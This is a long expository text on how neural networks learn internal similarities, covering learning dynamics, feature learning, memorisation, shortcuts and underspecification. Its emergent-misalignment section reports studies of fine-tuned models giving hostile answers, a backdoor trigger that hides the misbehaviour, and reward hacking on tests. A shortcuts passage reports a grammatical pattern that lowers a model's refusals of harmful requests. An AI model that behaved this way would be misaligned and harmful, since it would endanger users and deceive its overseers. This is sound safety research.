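The table compares how long a strong and a weak pattern take to reach half strength. The single-layer network has one weight in place of u and v, and follows τ da/dt = s − a.

| Network | Time for s = 4 | Time for s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
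| Two layers, a0 = 0.01, u and v equal | 0.75τ | 2.30τ |
| Two layers, u = 0 and v = 10 at the start | 0.007τ | 0.007τ |
| One layer, starting from 0.01 | 0.69τ | 0.68τ |

Only the two-layer network with small initial weights learns the strong pattern clearly before the weak one. At t = τ, it has learned 88 per cent of the strong pattern and 7 per cent of the weak one.

Smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau but not the rise. For s = 1, going from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength takes about 2.2τ from any small starting value. Reaching the first 10 per cent takes 1.2τ if a0 is 0.01 and 3.5τ if a0 is 0.0001. On a graph of the whole training run, the network with the smaller a0 seems to learn nothing for a long time and then learn the pattern suddenly, even though it follows the same smooth equation throughout.

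### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Real data contain many patterns. For a linear network, a singular value decomposition finds them by splitting a table of items and their properties into separate patterns. Each pattern pairs a combination of items with a combination of properties and has a strength, called its singular value. Under the right conditions, a two-layer linear network learns each pattern separately, at the time given by the formula above.

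Saxe and colleagues use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as an example. In a slightly extended version, all four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Each item has its own input, and the network has to output the item's properties. The table contains four patterns:

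| Pattern | Strength | Time to half strength (a0 = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.05τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1.49τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 2.30τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 2.30τ |

The difference between animals and plants is stronger than the difference between the canary and the salmon because it involves all four items. Saxe and colleagues also show that an item's hidden representation has one coordinate for each pattern, equal to √a times the item's position in that pattern, up to a rotation of the whole space. So we can follow the similarities through training:

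| Time | Cosine of canary and salmon | Cosine of canary and oak | Output "flies" for salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| τ | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 2τ | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| End | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0 |

At first the network treats all the items as more alike, because it has learned mainly what they share. It then separates animals from plants, and later the canary from the salmon.

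The last column shows a temporary mistake. The network's output for whether a salmon flies rises to about 0.30 near t = 1.8τ, then returns to zero, although no example links salmon and flying. By that time, the network has learned that animals fly more than plants do, but it has not yet separated the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues prove that single-layer linear networks never make such mistakes, and they compare the mistakes to false beliefs in children, such as the belief that worms have bones.

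To go beyond small tables, the researchers generated data from a branching tree, in which properties pass from parent to child and occasionally change. Broader distinctions in such data have larger singular values, so the network learns them first. The calculated positions of the hidden representations looked much like those from an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The resemblance is between two plots of the representations, so it supports the general order of learning but not the exact times.

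The network learns the strongest distinctions first, and these aren't always the broadest. If mid-level categories, such as birds and fish, are unusually different from each other, the distinctions at that level can have the largest singular values, and the network then learns them first.

Some categories are too weak to learn at all. Suppose a category consists of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f properties, hidden among Nₒ items and N_f properties. If each of these properties appears with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere, the network can detect the category only when

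[(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1

With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties, out of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties in total, then gives 1,600/1,265 ≈ 1.26, just above the threshold. With 35 of each, the result is 0.97 and the network would miss the category, even though someone who already knew which items belonged to it could easily see what they had in common.

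### What the solution needs

The network learns patterns separately only under certain conditions. The initial weights must be small, and the learning rate must be low enough for the network to process many examples before its weights change much. The inputs must be nearly uncorrelated and have similar variances. Photographs are far from meeting this condition because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If one combination of inputs varies much more than the others, the network may learn a pattern linked to it early for that reason alone. The formula also assumes squared error and a network without nonlinear steps.

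Networks still seem to learn a few strong patterns first when some of these conditions fail. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier batches and weight decay all strengthen this tendency, and that nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complex ones. The tendency may help networks generalise, because stopping training before they learn the weak patterns leaves out much of the noise, though stopping then would also leave out any rare distinction that matters.

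### The input directions that the first layer amplifies

The solutions for linear networks describe the similarities in advance. For nonlinear networks, researchers have looked for a rule that describes them after training. The first layer, before its nonlinear step, turns an input x into W1x, so the dot product of two inputs in that layer is

(W1x)·(W1x′) = xᵀ(W1ᵀW1)x′

The matrix W1ᵀW1 therefore determines which input directions count in the comparison. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) that training makes this matrix resemble another one, which measures how the output responds to the input. Let ∇ₓf be the list of rates at which the output changes as each input number changes. (The tangent kernel uses the gradient with respect to the parameters instead.) The average gradient outer product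 is

G = average over the data of ∇ₓf (∇ₓf)ᵀ

and the neural feature ansatz is the proposal that, after training,

W1ᵀW1 ∝ Gᵖ

for some power p. An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution, which one then tests. Raising G to a power keeps its eigenvectors and changes only how much weight each one has. In words, the first layer amplifies the input directions that most affect the output. Two inputs that differ only in a direction the output ignores should then end up close together.

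We can test the ansatz on the small network with an adjustable output scale. Its output is x1, so G has an entry of 1 for x1 and zeros elsewhere. After rich training, W1ᵀW1 has entries of 10.2 for x1 and 2 for x2. If we treat G and W1ᵀW1 as lists of numbers, their cosine is 0.98. After lazy training, both entries are about 2 and the cosine is 0.71, the same as before training. The ansatz nearly holds after rich training and fails after lazy training, although the two networks compute the same function.

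There are proofs for some linear cases. If a deep linear network with one output starts from very small, balanced weights, every layer ends up with the same strength c along a single direction. The output then changes along that direction at a rate of cᴸ, where L is the number of layers. G therefore has strength c²ᴸ and W1ᵀW1 has strength c², so the power p must be 1/L. Tansley, Massart and Cartis proved this dependence on depth in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), extending an earlier result for two layers. They also proved that, with weight decay, linear networks that start from unbalanced weights approach the same relation as training continues.

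For some architectures with nonlinear activations, Tansley and colleagues found counterexamples in which the ansatz fails even though the network fits the training data arbitrarily closely. In practice, according to *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), the cosine between the two sides of the ansatz is typically high but below 1, and depends on the initial weights, architecture, data and training procedure. Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact", but say that it often predicts the leading eigenvectors of W1ᵀW1 very well. The rule is therefore safer to use for finding the few directions a layer amplifies most than for reconstructing the whole matrix.

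*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative that follows from the end of training. With weight decay, training stops only when the pull of the loss on each weight exactly balances the decay. Multiplying that condition for a weight matrix W by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, ∇ₕℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ, and λ is the strength of the decay. This holds for any layer that uses W only to multiply its input, and no approximation is involved. It does require training to have converged with weight decay, and it describes the layer through the remaining errors, which are harder to interpret than the directions that affect the output.

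The ansatz also led to a learning method that doesn't use a neural network. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel regression, computes G for the fitted function, uses G to change how the kernel compares inputs, and repeats. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) explains that this can work because the G of a fitted function often resembles that of the target after surprisingly few examples. So a rough first fit may already show which directions matter, and the next fit can concentrate on them.

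### Why learned features can need fewer examples

Suppose we freeze the hidden layer of the small network with an adjustable output scale and fit new output weights to one example, (1, 1) with target 1. Kernel regression on the hidden representations predicts 0.67 for (1, −1) after rich training and about 0 after lazy training. The correct value is 1 if the target depends only on x1. The richly trained network has learned to give little weight to x2, so the example at (1, 1) also provides information about (1, −1).

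The saving can be much larger with many input variables. The limiting kernel of the wide ReLU layer in the previous section depends only on the lengths of the two input vectors and the angle between them, so it treats all directions alike. With 100 input variables, there are 5,050 products of two variables and about 4.4 million products of four. A kernel that treats them all alike needs more data as these numbers grow, even if the target depends on a single direction. A network that finds the direction only has to learn 100 weights and a curve. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods for targets of this kind with normally distributed inputs.

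Finding the direction is the difficult part. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, study a simplified procedure for it, derived from the early training of networks with very small initial weights. At each layer it computes the matrix

C = average over the data of y · z zᵀ

where y is the label and z is the current representation. It keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring their signs, along with the direction that correlates most with the label. It then passes these features through a random nonlinear layer and repeats the procedure on the result.

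The matrix C can detect XOR even though no single input is correlated with the output. Let every input be −1 or +1 at random, and let y = x1x2, which is 1 when the first two inputs agree. The entry of C for x1 and x2 is then 1, and all the others average zero. The two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. A layer that can compute squares can recover y from them, because (x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)² = 4x1x2.

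With a limited number of examples, sampling noise makes the other entries of C not exactly zero. For 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, this noise produces eigenvalues of up to about 0.2, well below the signal of 1. With only 100 examples, the noise is larger than the signal, and the leading eigenvectors are mostly random. A feature therefore becomes learnable fairly suddenly as the data grow, once its correlation with the label exceeds the noise.

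Depth helps when each layer makes the next feature detectable in this way. Dandi and colleagues analyse a target with two hidden levels. It first computes about dᵋ features, each a random quadratic function of the d inputs, where ε is a small positive number, and then combines them in another quadratic function, whose value determines the label. In terms of the inputs, the label involves products of at least four numbers, and a fixed kernel needs on the order of d⁴ examples to do better than guessing. The layered procedure finds the first set of features with somewhat more than d²⁺ᵋ examples. The second step is then an easy problem in far fewer dimensions.

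For d = 100 and ε = 1/2, there are 10 hidden features, and the two scales are 100 million and 100,000 examples. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the requirements grow, not how many examples are needed. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error fell at about the predicted scale, and the recovered features began to match those in the target at the same point.

The same model exposes a weakness in recursive feature machines. They first fit a predictor and then use its gradients, which carry little useful information if that fit is no better than a guess. Dandi and colleagues' analysis suggests that these machines also need about d⁴ examples for this model.

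The evidence is weaker on real data. Dandi and colleagues applied their procedure to CIFAR-10 photographs labelled as animals or vehicles. It did better than methods with fixed random features. With few examples or early in training, it also matched or beat networks trained by gradient descent, but gradient descent did better with more data and time. The researchers also predicted how many examples individual features would need, and the features became stable near those numbers. The first layer of a convolutional version learned colour and edge detectors like those in ordinary image networks.

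When Dandi and colleagues trained a network one layer at a time, each layer moved towards the features that their procedure had found. This clean sequence disappeared when they trained all the layers together, as is usual in practice. Their derivation covers only the start of training, with each layer's initial weights much smaller than those of the layer before, and the procedure uses only averages of pairs of features. They leave later training and transformers' attention layers to future work. In the solvable model, learning features in stages can provably save a great deal of data on a suitable target, but no one has shown that natural images or text have the same structure.

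### When learned features do not help

If the answer depends on every input direction equally, finding a few directions brings no advantage. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, worked out more precisely when it does, for the first step of gradient descent in an infinitely wide linear network. Before the step, the similarity between two inputs in every hidden layer is K(x, x′) = x·x′/d, where d is the number of inputs. Afterwards, in layer ℓ, it is

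K(x, x′) + η² c_ℓ g(x) g(x′), where g(x) = (1/n) Σ yᵢK(x, xᵢ)

The function g is a crude prediction that combines the training targets, weighting each by its example's similarity to x. Two inputs become more alike if their predictions have the same sign and less alike if the signs differ. The factor c_ℓ is ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, which is 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second and 385 in the tenth, so deeper layers change much more in one step.

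To see whether this helps, Bhandarkar and Hanin used the old and new similarities in ridge regression, a form of kernel regression that penalises large coefficients and so shrinks the predictions. Switching to the new similarities multiplies every prediction by the same number, which is at least 1. If the sign of the output decides between two classes, the chosen class stays the same. If the task is to predict a number, the larger predictions undo some of the shrinkage but also amplify the noise.

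The trade can be worthwhile when the inputs vary strongly in one direction and the target depends on that direction. Suppose there is one training example for every five input dimensions, and the variance along that direction is 11 times that in any other. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that the learned features then lower the best achievable error if the squared alignment between this direction and the target, divided by the noise variance, is between 0.13 and 0.48. Outside this range, the features may or may not help.

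They also proved that the advantage disappears if the inputs vary equally in all directions or if the special direction is unrelated to the target. In both cases, the best predictor uses the original similarities, with a penalty equal to the noise variance.

This negative result does not carry over to nonlinear networks. Bhandarkar and Hanin cite a 2022 paper by Ba and colleagues, who found that one large training step in a nonlinear two-layer network can improve predictions even when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Bhandarkar and Hanin's own analysis stops after the first step and tests the features in a separate regression, so it does not give the error of a fully trained network.

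Features that help with one task can worsen predictions on another. Suppose we again fit new output weights to (1, 1) with target 1 in the small network trained richly on x1, but the answer now depends on x2. The network still predicts 0.67 for (1, −1), although the correct value is now −1. With the lazily trained hidden layer, the prediction is about 0, which is closer.

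## Testing a fitted network on new inputs

Finding out whether the similarities a network has learned suit a task requires testing it on inputs outside its training set. Four tests give different kinds of evidence.

| Test | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the same source | A low error means the network will do about as well on other inputs from that source |
| The same architecture trained on random labels | If it fits them, a low training loss on the true labels is not evidence that it has found a pattern |
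| Examples from changed conditions | A low error means the network does not depend on cues that this change removes |
| Several training runs compared | Agreement means the answers do not depend on the random start of one run |

### Held-out data

Suppose a network gets a fraction p of all new inputs wrong. About 95 per cent of the time, its error rate on n held-out examples will be within 2√(p(1 − p)/n) of p. With p = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this margin is 0.6 percentage points, however many parameters the network has.

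The formula assumes that the held-out examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same source. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The estimate is too optimistic if someone has used the held-out examples to choose between many networks.

Duplicates are another problem, because a network can recall the answer to a test example that also appears in its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used web text from which others had already removed duplicates. Cutting the text into pieces of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) made 1 to 2 per cent of the pieces duplicates, so they had to remove duplicates again.

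### Random labels

In 2016, researchers commonly attributed good test results to a limit on what a network could fit, which might come from its architecture or from regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that restrain the parameters). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training standard networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. The table shows their results without regularisation.

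| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

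Guessing at random among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy. The networks memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels. They could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

When trained on true labels, Inception achieved most of its test accuracy without regularisation. It scored 85.75 per cent without weight decay or random cropping of the images, and 89.05 per cent with both.

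Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can produce any chosen outputs for any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction first projects the inputs onto a line so that they land at different points. Suppose three inputs land at 1, 2 and 3, and we want the outputs 1, 0 and 1. Hidden units with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 switch on one after another. The first unit's output weight must be 2 to produce the first output, the second's must be −6 to correct the second output, and the third's must be 10 to correct the third. Each new unit leaves the earlier outputs unchanged, so this works for any number of inputs. For 50,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, the construction needs 103,072 parameters, far fewer than the networks in the table have.

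Inception's test accuracy was 86 per cent in one case and 10 per cent in the other, with the same capacity in both, so capacity alone cannot explain the success. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the set of available functions is too limited to fit arbitrary labels. These networks can fit arbitrary labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the networks' success does not contradict the theory, which never ruled out good results without the guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a similarly limited conclusion, that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak to be informative.

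A network can also memorise examples and learn a pattern in the same training run. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network can learn something about the images even when all the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained this way and then fine-tuned on fresh images sometimes performed better as a result. Under other conditions they performed worse, because their later layers had become specialised to the random labels.

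### A preference for simple functions

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that existing theory can explain these results. He says a model can be flexible enough to fit any data and still favour simple functions when they fit. His main example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, that line is the fit with the smallest penalty, but the model can still use the higher powers to fit noise. He also used a Gaussian process, a kernel method, to reproduce the experiment with partly random labels, so the effect isn't peculiar to neural networks.

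The theorem he relies on assigns each possible function h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If P gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a function h that takes C bits to store. The table shows the result for 50,000 training images, with zero training error and δ = 0.05.

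| Function | Size in bits | Upper limit on expected error |
|---|---|---|
| A network that compresses to 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 26% |
| A typical function that fits random labels from ten classes | at least 166,000 | 107% |
| The Inception network, stored at 32 bits per parameter | 53 million | about 1,900% |

Only the first limit is informative, since an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Compression can help with true labels but not with random ones, which have no shorter description than the list of labels itself. For true labels on CIFAR-10, Wilson cites a limit of 16.6 per cent for a network with millions of parameters.

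Sterkenburg and colleagues object that there is no neutral measure of how simple a single function is. A function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Counting parameters does not solve this, since the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter but can fit very irregular labels. They accept that compression bounds can be informative, but only when the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in a language chosen in advance. That this holds for real data is an assumption about the problem.

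The theorem's guarantee holds once someone has compressed a network and measured its training error, without assuming that the world is simple, so Wilson is right that an old result can be used to tell the two cases apart. But the theorem doesn't explain why training on photographs leads to a compressible function. The review *Deep learning* (2021) suggests that the training algorithm favours some of the functions that fit perfectly. Wilson instead cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fitted the data, and the resulting network generalised about as well as a trained one. If that holds for large networks, simple functions may just occupy more of the parameter space. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to compress better, and Simon and colleagues write that there is still no unified explanation of why networks learn so well.

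### How much a language model can memorise

A language model's training text contains both general patterns and details that occur only once. To measure memorisation apart from the learning of patterns, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. If a trained model gives the sequence probability p, a standard compression method can use the model to encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so the model has stored the difference, about 704 + log₂ p bits.

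They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of sequences. The total stored rose with the amount of data and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is equal to about 35,700 complete sequences. Models that use 16 bits for each number averaged 3.5 bits per parameter, and those that use 32 averaged 3.8, so the extra precision added little storage.

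By this measure, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about seven terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. That model can't have memorised most of its training data word for word, but it can memorise passages that appear often in it. Some commercial models can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book.

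Other studies give different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated 2 bits per parameter for facts seen 1,000 times each. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured small transformers on random labels, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used random binary sequences.

| Study | Bits per parameter |
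|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.5–3.8 |
| Song and Ye | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5–1 |

Some of the gap probably comes from the amount of training. Morris and colleagues' runs processed about two billion sequences, counting repeats, compared with 51 million in Nguyen and colleagues' longest runs. Nguyen and colleagues also counted a sequence only if the model predicted at least 90 per cent of its bits. The figure of 3.6 is therefore a measurement specific to one kind of model and training.

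Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They found that, with long training and careful tuning, the width needed to memorise N random facts grew only as the logarithm of N, for up to 49,920 facts. However, the width doesn't include the table of embeddings, which has one embedding for each entity and grew with the number of facts. The information in N random facts grows at least in proportion to N, and the rest of the network can hold only a fixed number of bits per parameter. For large N, most of the information must therefore be in the table, so the result is compatible with a roughly constant capacity per parameter when all parameters are counted.

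A network with enough capacity to memorise its training examples may not do so. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised until their capacity was full and only then began to generalise. They suggest that a model that can't store every text separately has to share information between texts. But on division modulo a prime number, a task with a compact rule, Song and Ye found that some small transformers with enough capacity to memorise the training examples learned the rule without memorising first.

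Their explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the network is faster at memorising the training examples or at learning the rule. The time needed to memorise random labels depended mainly on the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data when that fraction is 0.1 and about 3,100 when it is 0.5. Larger networks memorise the same data faster, so they often fit the training examples long before they learn the rule. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

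### Shortcuts

A network can pass a held-out test by using a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label only in the collected data. Zech, Badgeley, Liu and colleagues (2018) measured one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems, where pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the images from one and 1 per cent from the other. They scored the network by the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

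The network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospital systems it was trained on, but 0.815 on images from a third. Networks could also identify which of the two training systems an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ranking images by hospital system alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined data. When the researchers equalised the pneumonia rates of the two training systems, the score on the third was no longer significantly lower. Treating images from the same hospital system as similar had lowered the training loss, but it did not help with images from other systems.

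Language models can do something similar with grammar. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar, Sagun and colleagues, 2025) found that models associate sentence patterns with subjects. If questions about places in a model's training data often share a grammatical pattern, the model may answer a meaningless question in that pattern by naming a country. The researchers also added a pattern typical of harmless requests to 1,000 harmful ones, and the refusal rate of one model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, fell from 40 to 2.5 per cent. The harmful content was still there, so the model was evidently responding partly to the familiar pattern.

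Ordinary held-out data contain the same cues as the training data, so they can't reveal whether a network relies on a shortcut. To find out, a tester has to break the link between cue and label, for example with images from another hospital or sentences with familiar grammar and different content. A good result then rules out reliance only on the cues that the change affects.

### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

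Sometimes the data contain no misleading cue and still do not determine what the network should do on other inputs. This is underspecification, the condition in which many different fitted functions do equally well on the available data. XOR gives a small example. Network B has the same architecture as network A but different parameters:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

One hidden unit responds when x1 is larger and the other when x2 is larger, so the output is the absolute difference between the inputs. Network A's output depends only on the sum of the inputs. Both networks are right on all four training inputs.

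| Input (x1, x2) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The four training inputs are the corners of a square. The two networks agree on all four edges and nowhere inside, so testing more points on the edges would not distinguish them. Preferring the simpler network does not help much either, since each has nine parameters, all small whole numbers. The right output at (2, 0) depends on what the inputs mean, which the truth table does not specify.

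D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in large networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Accuracy averaged about 76 per cent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and about 20 per cent on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The ordinary test scores did not show which networks would be most accurate on pixelated images. The researchers found similar effects in medical imaging, where networks with nearly equal test scores differed more on images from a type of camera not used in training.

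Differences can be much larger in language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On pairs such as "the judge advised the doctor" and "the doctor advised the judge", where the second sentence has the same words as the first but does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

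Newer work suggests that the training data affect how much runs differ. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models on English grammar tasks where a rule based on word order and a rule based on sentence structure both fit the training examples. With some mixtures of sentences, nearly all runs learned the same rule. With intermediate mixtures, the rule they learned varied with the random start. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2025) compared repeated runs of language models with up to 410 million parameters and found them largely consistent, apart from a few outliers. However, they mostly used standard measures of performance, on which underspecified networks tend to agree.

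Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning that the data do not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because every run may have learned the same shortcut. For example, retraining the pneumonia network from 50 random starts would not have removed the link between hospital and disease in the data.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its answers to questions that seem unrelated to that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, the model gave dangerous advice or said that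 AI should rule over people.

Another model graded the answers. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it classed about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people, and none of the original GPT-4o's. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better guide to unselected questions.

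The researchers fine-tuned other copies of the model as controls:

- Secure code in answer to similar requests did not produce the effect.
- The same insecure code did not produce it either when the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.
- A model trained to comply with harmful requests gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions, though it complied with harmful requests much more often than the insecure-code model.
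- When the training examples contained insecure code only if a particular trigger phrase was present, misaligned answers also appeared almost only with the trigger. A tester who did not know the phrase would have missed them.

Training on insecure code changed the model's answers to unrelated questions, so the code and the questions must have been similar in some respect, as measured by the tangent kernel. Subject matter alone cannot explain this, because training on secure code had no such effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) also produced the effect without any code, by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. After this fine-tuning, up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned.

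Another possibility is that the examples share an apparent intention or character. On this account, training made the model more like an assistant that harms its users, which also affects its other answers. The control with the security class supports this, because the answers contained the same code and only the user's reason differed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found an internal pattern in GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters, which became more active after such fine-tuning. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how often the model gave misaligned answers.

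In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained by trial and error on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat the automatic tests of its code and then misbehaved in other ways too. Telling the model during training that such cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. How the model behaved in other situations seems to have depended on what the cheating implied about the assistant.

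Betley and colleagues also got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in a code-like format. Dickson (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, fine-tuned nine open models on the insecure-code data and found a much lower average rate of misaligned answers than Betley and colleagues did. The rate was 0.68 per cent, up from 0.07 per cent before fine-tuning. Requiring answers in JSON, a structured data format, roughly doubled the rate compared with prose. A shared format cannot explain the difference between the insecure-code and security-class controls, but it may strengthen an effect that has another cause.

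Even if character is the relevant similarity, the model could have learned to behave badly only on the subject of its training examples. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2026) compares this narrow outcome with the broad one, in which the model behaves badly on other subjects too. Both fit the fine-tuning data, much as networks A and B both fit the XOR table. The researchers obtained the narrow version by penalising changes to the model's answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to the broad version, which had a lower loss for the same size of parameter change and was less sensitive to small disturbances of the parameters.

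## Measuring similarity inside networks and comparing networks

Networks A and B give the same outputs for the four XOR inputs, but their hidden layers differ. Network A's hidden layer represents (0, 1) and (1, 0) identically, while network B's represents (0, 0) and (1, 1) identically. With two hidden units, we can find such differences with a little arithmetic. For a layer with thousands of units, we choose a set of inputs, build the layer's similarity matrix, compare it with another network's matrix, and check the resulting score against the score expected by chance.

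### From a layer to a similarity matrix

The inputs limit what the comparison can find. If they are all photographs of cats, the result doesn't show how a network arranges trucks. Researchers also have to choose a layer and, for a transformer, a way to turn its output into a single representation, because each layer computes a separate list of numbers for every image patch or token. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) averaged over the tokens in language models. For image models, it used the class token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image.

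With n inputs, the similarity matrix has n rows and n columns, and entry (i, j) is the similarity between the network's representations of inputs i and j, for instance their dot product. Comparing two networks' representations directly is difficult because the fifth unit of one need not correspond to the fifth unit of the other, and the layers may differ in width. But if both networks are given the same inputs, their similarity matrices have the same size, and row i refers to the same input in both.

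### When the cosine is arbitrary

The entries are often cosines, but some training methods leave the cosine undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus pointed this out in 2024 in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, using the kind of model that recommends films. Such a model has one embedding for each viewer and one for each film, and predicts a rating from their dot product.

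Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every viewer by 3, every predicted rating stays the same, but the two films move to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and their cosine becomes 0.8. If we instead divide the films' first coordinate by 3 and multiply the viewers' by 3, the ratings again stay the same but the cosine becomes −0.8, so we can't use the ratings to determine which cosine is right.

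The regularisation determines whether training fixes the scale of the embeddings. A penalty on the predicted ratings alone leaves the scale free. Weight decay on both sets of embeddings fixes it, because enlarging one set then adds more to the penalty than shrinking the other removes. But the cosines then depend on the form and strength of the penalty, which people normally choose to improve predictions.

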